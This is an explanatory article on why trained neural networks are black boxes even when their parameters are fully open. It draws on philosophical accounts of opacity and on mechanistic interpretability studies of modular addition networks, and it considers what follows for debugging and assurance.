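# Machine learning models as black boxes: why learned parameters are hard to understand, and what follows for debugging and certification

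## What a black box is and what a trained model contains

In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program does a task well, without anyone writing out the steps of the task. The result is a trained model. Such models now estimate whether loan applicants will repay, look for tumours in scans and answer questions in plain language. People often call these models black boxes, which are systems known only by their inputs and outputs, either because someone keeps the inside secret or because nobody understands it.

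A trained model can be a black box even when nothing about it is secret. Its developer can print every number it contains, follow the arithmetic from an input to its output, and still be unable to say why the model gave that answer. With ordinary software, an engineer who has the complete program and a record of what it did can usually find the reason, given enough time.

The philosopher Creel (2020) writes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that scientists, too, depend on computing systems whose opacity often cannot be removed, which makes it harder to explain results and notice errors. One of Creel's examples is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where detectors register 600 million collisions a second and sorting software discards all but about 100. Physicists there considered replacing this software with a faster machine learning system, but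 nobody could explain the new system's decisions in terms of what made one collision interesting and another not. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to be able to check the procedure that discards nearly all of their data.

### Code, parameters and training

Source code is text in a programming language that tells a computer what to do. A traditional loan program might contain a line, written by a programmer, that refuses any applicant whose debts exceed half a year's income. The quantities in that line have names, and somebody chose the limit for a reason. If the bank changes its policy, a programmer can edit that line.

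A neural network, the kind of model that most discussions of black boxes are about, has no such line. It consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) describes the usual arrangement as an input layer, an output layer and one or more "hidden" layers between them, and notes that networks with several hidden layers are called "deep". Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The perceptron, an early network from 1958, had a single output neuron of this kind. Creel explains that it returned one if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold and zero otherwise.

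Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 0.5 and −1. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 = −0.5. Many modern networks use a function that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron's output is 0. If the inputs are 6 and 2, the sum is 1 and so is the output. The weights are parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The outputs 0 and 1 are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

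Training usually starts from random parameters. A training program runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The program then works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each parameter *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with *w*, and η is a small step size that the developer picks.

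A model with one parameter can illustrate a training step. Suppose the model multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 0.5. For an input of 2, the model outputs 1, but the desired output is 3. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4, and its slope with respect to *w* is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. A step size of 0.05 therefore increases *w* by 0.4, to 0.9. The output is now 1.8, and the loss has fallen to 1.44. Training a large model means repeating this step for all the parameters at once, over a very large number of batches.

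According to Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers choose a model's architecture (the type of system and its set of adjustable parameters), the learning algorithm and the data. They do not normally choose the parameters' final values, and to that extent they do not decide how the model solves its problem. Zednik sees this as the source of the trouble but also as the method's great strength, since training often finds subtle solutions that a programmer would have been unlikely to think of.

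A working system has two parts that are easy to confuse, the code that runs the model and the file of parameters that the code loads. The code multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, layer after layer, and a competent engineer can explain every line of it. The same code can sort X-rays or photographs of clouds, depending on which file it loads. An engineer who reads the code therefore learns how the arithmetic proceeds but almost nothing about which inputs will lead to which outputs. The code can contain ordinary bugs, but when a model mistakes a shadow for a tumour, often no line of code is at fault.

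### Sealed boxes and open ones

The term "black box" is older than machine learning. In electrical engineering, it referred to the problem of working out what is inside a sealed box by applying voltages to its input terminals and taking readings from its output terminals. Sometimes engineers faced this problem with a real device, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight developed a defect and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. An investigator in this position can learn only from a record of inputs and the outputs that followed them. Regularities in the record allow predictions but do not identify the mechanism, because many different circuits can behave identically at the terminals.

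The philosopher and physicist Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, gave the approach a mathematical form that applies to physical, biological and social systems. The theory relates each response to the stimuli the box receives. Bunge called it "superficial" because it ignores the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli and responses, and he built it partly to show the limits of the approach. Software engineers still use the term in a similar sense. In black-box testing, a tester compares outputs with the specification and doesn't look at the source code, even if it is available.

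People then ignore the inside of a black box either by choice or because it has a cover that someone could remove. Suppose a bank scores applicants by a secret rule: two points for each year in the current job, minus five for each missed payment, and a loan for anyone who reaches ten. The rule is simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand. A rejected applicant who has never seen it cannot tell what went wrong, but the bank could explain the decision by publishing the rule, which fits in one sentence.

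The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its parameters, so anyone with a suitable computer can download them, run the model and record every activation. The whole calculation is open to inspection, though the training data may well remain secret. Even so, an expert who looks through the parameters will not learn why the model answered a particular question as it did.

Müller uses "shallow opacity" for cases where the institution that runs a system could find out the reasons for a decision but does not share them, which he treats as an exercise of power. In "standard opacity", the experts do not know the reasons either. In "deep opacity", they could not find out, whatever effort they made. Calling a system deeply opaque is a much stronger claim, and a failure to understand the system so far is weak evidence for it. Zednik points out that the impossibility in such discussions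 is usually practical. It comes from limited time, money and computing power, so better tools of analysis can reduce it.

### Three classifications of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy, as with the bank's scoring rule. The second is technical illiteracy. For example, a court may obtain a program's full source code but have nobody who can read it. The third is the scale of machine learning and the way it works, as with the open-weight language model. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell attributes this third kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. Disclosure helps against secrecy, and education or a hired expert helps against illiteracy, but none of these does much about the mismatch.

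Creel sets secrecy and illiteracy aside, and asks what skilled people with full access can fail to know. The answer has three levels.

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. With the weights of a modest image classifier, an engineer can trace every neuron's response to a new picture and so predict the label. It may remain unclear why the network succeeds or how much each neuron contributes.
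- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages. The comparison uncovered coding errors, among them errors of numerical integration that cosmologists had not known about.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Telescopes that hang from balloons high in the atmosphere are exposed to cosmic rays, which can flip single bits in their electronics and corrupt the data. Someone who studied only the algorithm and the code would have trouble finding such an error.

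Creel argues that a system can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Trained models most conspicuously lack functional transparency, but machine learning involves two algorithms, one that does the training and one that training produces. Developers can understand the first thoroughly and still barely understand the second. Writing software by hand doesn't guarantee understanding either. Climate models are built up over many years, and their programmers add local fixes that make the model run but have no basis in theory. After enough of these fixes, there may be nobody who can still state the algorithm.

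*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, an input *x* leads to the prediction *y*, and training-opaque if they cannot explain how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data.

A doctor may explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer. The first explanation relies on features of the case at hand and the second on past experience. Inference-opacity hinders the first kind of explanation, and training-opacity hinders the second. Søgaard describes a case that shows how hard the second kind can be: two networks with different random starting values, trained on the same data in the same order, will be influenced by different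 examples. Søgaard uses the definitions to argue that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, and that training that depends on the order of the data is enough to make it training-opaque. Both kinds of opacity fall under the functional level in Creel's scheme, so the definitions refine that scheme.

### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

All of these definitions mention or assume a person who does not know something. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers disagree on whether opacity is a property of AI systems or of the situation of the people who deal with them. Zednik takes the latter view and builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. Zednik takes "relevant" to mean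 whatever the person could cite to explain the output, which depends on the person's job. He applies this to a system that assesses loan risk, using a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues.

| Role | Person in the loan example | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | The format of each input, such as the order of year, month and day in a date of birth |
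| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means a relatively high risk |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision |
| Data-subject | Past borrower whose records served for training | Which personal data the training set holds |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Creator | Software engineer | Which internal variables connect input to output, and how to change them |

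One system can therefore be transparent to the teller and opaque to the engineer who built it. Most people in the table do not need to look inside the system. The applicant and the regulator want to know which facts about the world the output depends on, and a list of parameters would be useless to them. The engineer does have to look inside, but Zednik argues that single parameter values are rarely useful even then. A loan model might combine its inputs into its own categories, including one that roughly matches "foolhardy", and place a past victim of a Ponzi scheme in that category. An engineer who had identified the category and knew how it affected the output could intervene.

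Engineers want to understand a system for four reasons. The first is to predict what it will do with untried inputs. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks in the photographs stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to distinguish the weather instead. An engineer who knew this could predict its mistakes in overcast weather, but one who had seen only its high score on similar photographs could not.

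Engineers also want to locate faults. If a loan model rates a safe applicant as risky, the cause may be a date typed in the wrong format, a bug in the code, failing hardware or something in the parameters. Engineers have standard ways to look for the first three.

Once engineers find a fault, they must remove it without changing the rest of the system's behaviour. In ordinary code, they can often judge from the text how much a change will affect. Zednik notes that with a trained model, there is often no way to know in advance whether altering one parameter will transform the system's behaviour or make no noticeable difference.

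The fourth aim is assurance, which means that an engineer can give a regulator or a customer grounds for believing that the system will behave acceptably in use. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether assurance requires understanding the system or whether a good enough record of performance will do. For the loan model, the regulator wants to know whether a foreign birthplace counts against an applicant. The bank's engineers would have to answer even though no line of code addresses this, and any link between birthplace and the decision may arise through a combination of other inputs.

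## One calculation as source code and as learned weights

For one very simple task, researchers have translated most of a trained network's parameters into a procedure that people can follow. The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. In Python, the whole task is one line of code, `(a + b) % 113`, where `%` means "take the remainder". Anyone who knows these symbols can predict and explain the output for any pair of numbers.

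For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to do the same task. The network receives three symbols: the numbers *a* and *b*, and an equals sign. A table of parameters, the embedding, turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then carries information about *a* and *b* to the position of the equals sign, where a layer of 512 neurons processes it. Finally, the network computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score.

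These sizes imply about 227,000 parameters. The complete table of answers has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, one for each pair of inputs, so the network has about 18 parameters per entry. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

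### From numbers to angles

The network's method resembles adding angles on a clock face. Each of the 12 numbers is 30° further round than the last, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The two angles sum to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°. The number at 90° is 3, which equals 7 + 8 modulo 12.

A network has no built-in operation for adding angles, so it works with the coordinates of points on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of each angle. For 7 these are −0.866 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.866. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

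- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°. To turn this point into an answer, the network scores each candidate *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

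For 113 numbers, the network uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *n* is at the angle 2π*kn*/113 in radians, so counting from 0 to 113 takes *k* full turns. The score of a candidate *c* is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is 0 or 113, and every cosine equals 1.

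The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why angles suit the task. Adding a fixed number to *n* turns the circle by the same angle, whatever *n* is. A few waves can therefore represent the whole addition table, so the network does not need to store each entry separately.

A single frequency would in principle be enough, but a tiny error elsewhere in the network could change the result. With *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 3.19° apart, and the cosine of 3.19° is 0.9985, so the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. A higher frequency does not help, because 113 is prime and each frequency only rearranges the same 113 points. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 8 × 14 = 112 places round the circle, one short of a full turn, so it also scores 0.9985.

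But different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. As Nanda and colleagues point out, the answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.990 at *k* = 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.962 on those two waves, but −0.65 at *k* = 52. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, which increases the margin from 0.0015 to 2.4.

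### Evidence for this account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the parameters using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had significant strength in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. Cosines at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores across all 1.4 million combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

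A pattern in the parameters may play no part in producing the answer, so they also changed the network's internal values. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. In the output of the neuron layer, ten directions correspond to the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. These results are strong evidence for the account because it correctly predicted which changes would ruin the network and which would do no harm.

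Nanda and colleagues also write that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. They repeated the training with four other random seeds and found three or four important frequencies each time, but mostly different ones. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The general method carried over, but someone had to look for the frequencies again in each network. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes a well-known image classifier from 2012 with 60 million parameters, about 260 times as many as the network Nanda and colleagues analysed. Image classification also has no known formula for what makes a picture a picture of a dog.

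### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two network designs on the same task, here addition modulo 59. One had an ordinary attention layer, like the network above. In the other, the attention layer always gave both inputs the same weight, so it could add their representations but not multiply them. Zhong and colleagues call the angle-adding method the "clock". They found that the design with fixed attention used a different method, which they call the "pizza".

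The pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 sum to 3, and their midpoint is at 225°, slightly inside the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also sum to 3, is directly opposite, at 45°. Every pair that sums to 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two points, and each sum has its own line. Doubling either angle gives the position of the answer, since 2 × 45° = 90° and 2 × 225° = 450°, which is the same position as 90°.

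The weakness of this method is pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. In the formula for the scores, an extra factor expresses the problem:

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)

The factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The clock formula lacks this factor, so the two formulas make different predictions. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the embedding, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with that one circle to 91.4% with three circles together, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are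 usually not opposite on another.

Both formulas contain the same cosine of *a* + *b* − *c*, so deleting a frequency would damage both the clock and pizza algorithms. Such an experiment can show that the frequencies matter without showing how the network combines them.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) identified another gap in the early accounts, which described what entered and left the neuron layer but not how the neurons turned one into the other. They found that in pizza networks, neurons with the same frequency respond most strongly at different angles, spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up their outputs approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle. The integral is a multiple of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59), so the neuron layer does the doubling that the pizza method needs. Yip and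 colleagues could also bound the error of this approximation from the parameters, without running the network on every input.

### Attempts to unify the readings

If two small networks can learn unrelated methods for the same simple task, findings about one large model are less likely to apply to another. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the methods are related. They compare all of them to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers in that range satisfy each condition, but only 10 satisfies both.

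A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so a network can do this only approximately. According to McCracken and colleagues, each neuron in the first layer is active when the answer falls within a group of numbers close together on that neuron's circle. Groups from different frequencies overlap at the right answer. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments on clocks, pizzas and simpler networks were consistent with this. They say a network can solve the task with one frequency, but training rarely produces such a network because its margins are poor.

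In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), the same group compared the shapes that activations form in hundreds of trained networks and found the pizza's disc in both of Zhong's designs. The networks included a "clock" that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. The group concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. A design that keeps the two inputs separate formed a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, and the disc is a flattened version of that torus.

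These results make the readings look much less contradictory. But a description abstract enough to cover every network leaves out details of each one that an engineer would need in order to change it. The argument against the clock also assumes that each neuron in the first layer receives the sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*, which is an approximation, though it fits the measurements well.

More recent work examines how training arrives at such solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler networks without attention and found that one frequency comes to dominate the others within each neuron during training, with the random starting values largely determining which one. A single neuron's output is a noisy guide to the sum, but combining many neurons cancels out the noise, much as a majority vote does. However, *A Counterexample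 to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) describes a case where a lone neuron does not settle on one frequency, so training doesn't guarantee this pattern. In October 2026, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* used the same task to measure how much of the variation in a layer's activations depends only on the sum *a* + *b*.

All these accounts involve waves and a small or larger set of circles, depending on the design. The function fits in one line of Python, but after almost four years of work, the accounts still differ on what happens in the middle of the network.

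### What the source code conveys

In a real program, the line would come with more text around it. Suppose it controls a storage carousel with 113 slots:

```python
NUM_SLOTS = 113  # size of the storage carousel

def slot_after_turn(slot: int, steps: int) -> int:
    """Return the slot at the hatch after a turn."""
    if steps < 0:  # requirement 12: forward turns only
        raise ValueError("The carousel cannot turn backwards")
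    return (slot + steps) % NUM_SLOTS
```

Most of this text is there for human readers. The network has at best a rough counterpart for each part of it.

| What source code conveys | In the carousel program | Closest counterpart in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Names | `slot`, `steps` | None; researchers had to discover which activations carry the sum |
| Types | `int` marks a whole number | None; parameters and activations are all plain numbers |
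| Modules | A function that other code can call without knowing how it works | Layers, but all five frequencies pass through the same ones |
| Comments | The reason for the number 113 | None |
| Explicit conditions | Negative steps cause an error | A neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, whatever that sum represents |
| Link to a purpose | Requirement 12 | A low loss for the network as a whole |

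The difference matters when the calculation has to change. If the factory buys a carousel with 127 slots, a programmer edits one number in the source code. In the network, 113 determines the size of the embedding and the wavelength of every important pattern, so the practical option is to train a new network. Nobody would know its frequencies until someone repeated the analysis.

But names and comments can mislead, because the computer ignores them. The function would run the same if it were called `multiply`. A careful reader therefore checks the names against the operations, which is possible because the program keeps `slot` and `steps` as separate quantities and each operation on them has a fixed meaning.

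### Are weights like a compiled program?

It may be fairer to compare weights with a compiled program than with source code. A compiler usually translates source code in a language such as C into a binary, a long series of machine instructions that leaves out the comments and most of the names. Reverse engineers can still often work out what a binary does.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2022) treats the analogy between neural networks and compiled programs as a deep one. Parameters correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and activations to the contents of memory. Someone reverse engineering a program has to work out which parts of memory form a variable and what each variable means, because an instruction to add 5 to a variable is meaningless until they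 know what the variable represents. Olah considers coherent variables necessary for understanding a program at all, while modules make it easier to understand. He thinks the central task for neural networks is likewise to split activations into pieces that can be understood separately.

The modular addition network fits this part of the analogy well. Its parameters looked arbitrary until researchers found that certain combinations of activations represented the sines and cosines of a sum. Those combinations served as variables, and the parameters before and after them could then be understood as steps in a calculation.

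Olah also argues that a program is a much shorter description of its behaviour than a list of every input and output, and that parameters could be too. This is true of a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to list. But the addition network has 18 parameters for every entry in the table, so the description became short only after people found the formula.

The analogy with a compiled binary fails because a network's parameters don't come from source code. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says that training turns a goal directly into parameters and that "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Someone who reverse engineers a binary is trying to recover what a programmer wrote, and can expect familiar patterns such as loops and standard libraries. A network has no such original to recover, and it may use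 a method that no programmer would have chosen. The researchers who studied modular addition knew the correct function before they started, but nobody can write down the function for most tasks that people give to neural networks.

Olah expects any interesting real network to be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but he doesn't think it's impossible. He suggests starting with small parts of a network and gradually expanding from there to understand more of it.

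In *Software 2.0* (2017), Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, argues that a trained network does have source code, consisting of its training data and architecture, which training compiles into the parameters. He calls conventional programs "Software 1.0" and trained networks "Software 2.0". Programmers improve a network by adding and correcting examples. This describes the daily work of many developers well. It also explains why they accept working this way, since for many problems collecting examples of the desired behaviour is much easier than writing the program.

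The analogy between training and compiling is less convincing as an account of what a reader can learn. A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of the source for every input, whereas training only pushes the outputs towards the right answers on the examples. At an early stage, the addition network answered all 3,830 training pairs correctly but failed on most of the rest, so it had matched its "source code" without computing the function. The examples also don't determine the internal method, and different random starting values led to different frequencies. Karpathy acknowledges that the resulting networks work well but that it is very hard to tell how. He expects people in many fields to face a choice between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

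### The limits of reading ordinary code

The carousel program makes conventional software look easier to understand than it often is. Real programs can run to millions of lines, written by many people who have since left. The climate models Creel discusses, with their years of local fixes, are one example. O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0*, an article on how AI changes programming, remarks that most programmers have spent days staring at a program that should work but doesn't. Source code makes it possible for people to understand a system, but they may not have the time to do so.

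In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, if a checker could tell whether any given program adds modulo 113, we could use it to tell whether any program P stops. We would give the checker a new program that first runs P and then returns `(a + b) % 113`. This program adds correctly if P stops, and never answers if P runs for ever. But Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for all programs, whether they stop, so the checker cannot exist.

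Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from understanding a particular program, and the carousel function is easy to verify. The theorem also gives source code no advantage over networks. The addition network always stops after the same number of operations, a property Karpathy counts among the advantages of networks, and anyone can check it completely by running it on all 12,769 pairs. Larger networks have too many possible inputs to check this way, so proofs about them need other methods.

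A third, more recent reason for doubt is that much new code no longer has a human author who could explain it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the change to November 2025, when coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, "got really good". *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) reports that Karpathy now uses the term "Software 3.0" for programming by giving a language model instructions in plain language. A team may deploy thousands of lines of code that none of its members has read, with model-generated comments that may not match what anyone intended.

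Source code is easier to investigate than learned weights, even though it is too simple to say that people understand programs and do not understand networks. An engineer who suspects a fault in the carousel function, whether a person or a machine wrote it, can stop the program at the last line and read the values of `slot` and `steps`. If the remainder is wrong, either those values were already wrong or the line is. An engineer who stops the addition network halfway gets 512 activations, and someone has to find out what they represent before the engineer can use them to find a fault.

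## Why access to the parameters is not enough

Philosophers and engineers have blamed the opacity of networks on several properties. A network is large, its values vary continuously and its functions are nonlinear. Nobody assigned meanings to its parameters, and it learned from small batches of examples that arrived in a particular order. It matters which property is responsible, because if continuous values were the cause, developers could make networks transparent by allowing each parameter only two values.

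### Adding one property at a time

To find what makes networks opaque, Søgaard starts with a small model that people already understand, adds one property and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the reverse method, which removes a property from a network and checks whether the network becomes transparent, because there may be more than one cause. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

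A decision tree is a set of nested if-else questions that a program learns from data. For example, a tree that sorts coloured objects might return 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box if the object is red, and the reverse if it is blue. This tree is nonlinear, because no weighted sum of "red" and "cylinder" with a single threshold gives all four answers. Anyone can still follow its rules, so nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque.

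His other starting point is a Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs with each label and combines the results as if the features were independent. The table gives an example for each property.

| Property | Example | Søgaard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous values | A tree that asks whether someone is taller than six feet and older than 15 | Transparent |
| Nonlinearity | The tree for cylinders and boxes | Transparent |
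| Parameters without assigned meaning | A tree with a question about a compound quantity, such as volume times density | Transparent |
| Size | A tree with a million nested conditions | Inference-opaque |
| Training that depends on order | A perceptron that adjusts its weights as examples arrive | Training-opaque |

The argument about size rests on the limits of short-term memory. A positive film review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a person can understand that the four outweigh the two. Longer reviews contain more relevant words, eventually too many for anyone to keep in mind. Some large models can be explained briefly because only a few inputs matter, but many problems cannot be solved with so few. Size does not make a model training-opaque, however. Even in a huge Naive Bayes classifier, anyone with the training data can recompute a single parameter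 by counting.

Even a network with only two parameters would be training-opaque if nobody had recorded the order of its training examples, because each example's effect depends on the network's state when it arrives. Some learning methods avoid this problem. ID5R, for example, builds a decision tree one example at a time but produces the same tree from the same examples regardless of their order. Training history also cannot explain inference-opacity. A random number generator could, by an extraordinary coincidence, produce exactly the same parameters as a long training run, and the two networks would be equally hard to understand.

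Søgaard's verdict on parameters without assigned meaning is the most debatable. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) suggests that the weights between neurons may be "semantically meaningless". Søgaard replies that scientists often use compound quantities, which become hard to understand only when they combine too many inputs, so the problem is again size. But someone who reads "volume times density" already knows how the quantity is calculated. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Paul Humphreys holds that a network's representations are implicit and distributed, so people have to transform them to find out what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. The network for addition modulo 113 fits this account. Its 227,000 parameters became much easier to understand once researchers knew to look for waves, although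 their number had not changed.

### Do the properties act together?

Networks might be opaque because they have all five properties at once, in which case testing the properties separately could miss the real cause. Søgaard replies that many networks lack one of the properties, such as those with only two possible values for each parameter, and people still find them opaque. He also knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. For example, small online random forests, which combine several decision trees and update them as examples arrive, are easy to understand. He therefore proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, though he doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only cause.

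The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has since tried to explain some very small networks completely. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection from January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, a network with 10 parameters makes about one error in 13,000 cases, and the researchers could derive this rate from the parameters. They think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three numbers.

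Researchers did not fully explain a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters that handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out five neurons, which keep track of the largest number so far or of the largest with one position left out, but most of the other 11 have denser connections.

ARC's demanding standard for full understanding requires an analyst to derive the network's accuracy from its structure, without sampling examples. The derivation may not rely on more unexplained coincidences than training had to produce. Hilton (2026) still described these networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" in an August talk about them, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

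This does not refute Søgaard's hypothesis, because he doesn't say what size counts as small, and few people could keep 432 numbers in mind. But a Naive Bayes classifier with 432 parameters would be much easier to explain, because people can interpret each parameter separately. Size is probably enough to make a model inference-opaque, as Søgaard argues, but the interactions between parameters seem to determine how large it has to be.

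### Many weight lists for one function

Very different lists of parameters can describe exactly the same function. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order, so every output stays the same. Ten neurons have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, each with its own list of weights. For the 512 neurons of the modular addition network, the number of orders has 1,167 digits.

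Neurons that replace negative sums with zero can also have their weights rescaled without changing what the network computes. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 outputs 1 when its inputs are 6 and 2. If its outgoing weight is 4, it contributes 4 to the next layer. Doubling both incoming weights raises its output to 2, and halving the outgoing weight to 2 brings the contribution back to 4. The contribution also stays the same if the incoming weights are multiplied, and the outgoing weight divided, by any other positive factor, so there are infinitely many equivalent lists of parameters.

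An engineer therefore cannot tell whether two networks do the same thing by comparing their parameters one by one, or judge how important a weight is from its size alone. But these symmetries are a minor reason networks are hard to understand, because analysts can remove some of them by convention. ARC, for example, rescaled the neurons of its 10-parameter network so that every weight from the input was 1 or −1, which made the pattern easier to see without changing the function.

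Separate training runs can also produce networks that differ in more than the order and scale of their neurons. *Model Zoos* (2022), which presents a dataset of many trained networks, notes that different random starting values lead to different minima of the loss, even with the same data and architecture. The modular addition networks, for instance, learned different frequencies.

### Why training is hard to follow

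The training procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning class often have to program it, and concludes that there is nothing opaque about how people train networks. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that knowing the procedure is not enough to understand what happens when it runs, a problem they call "learning opacity". It includes questions such as why training converges or why grokking occurs, so it is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data led to the parameters.

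Stein and Raidl compare training a model with complex natural systems. Ecologists can never measure an ecosystem exactly, whereas researchers with the code, settings and data have a complete description of a training run. But these researchers often cannot predict even the run's general course without carrying it out.

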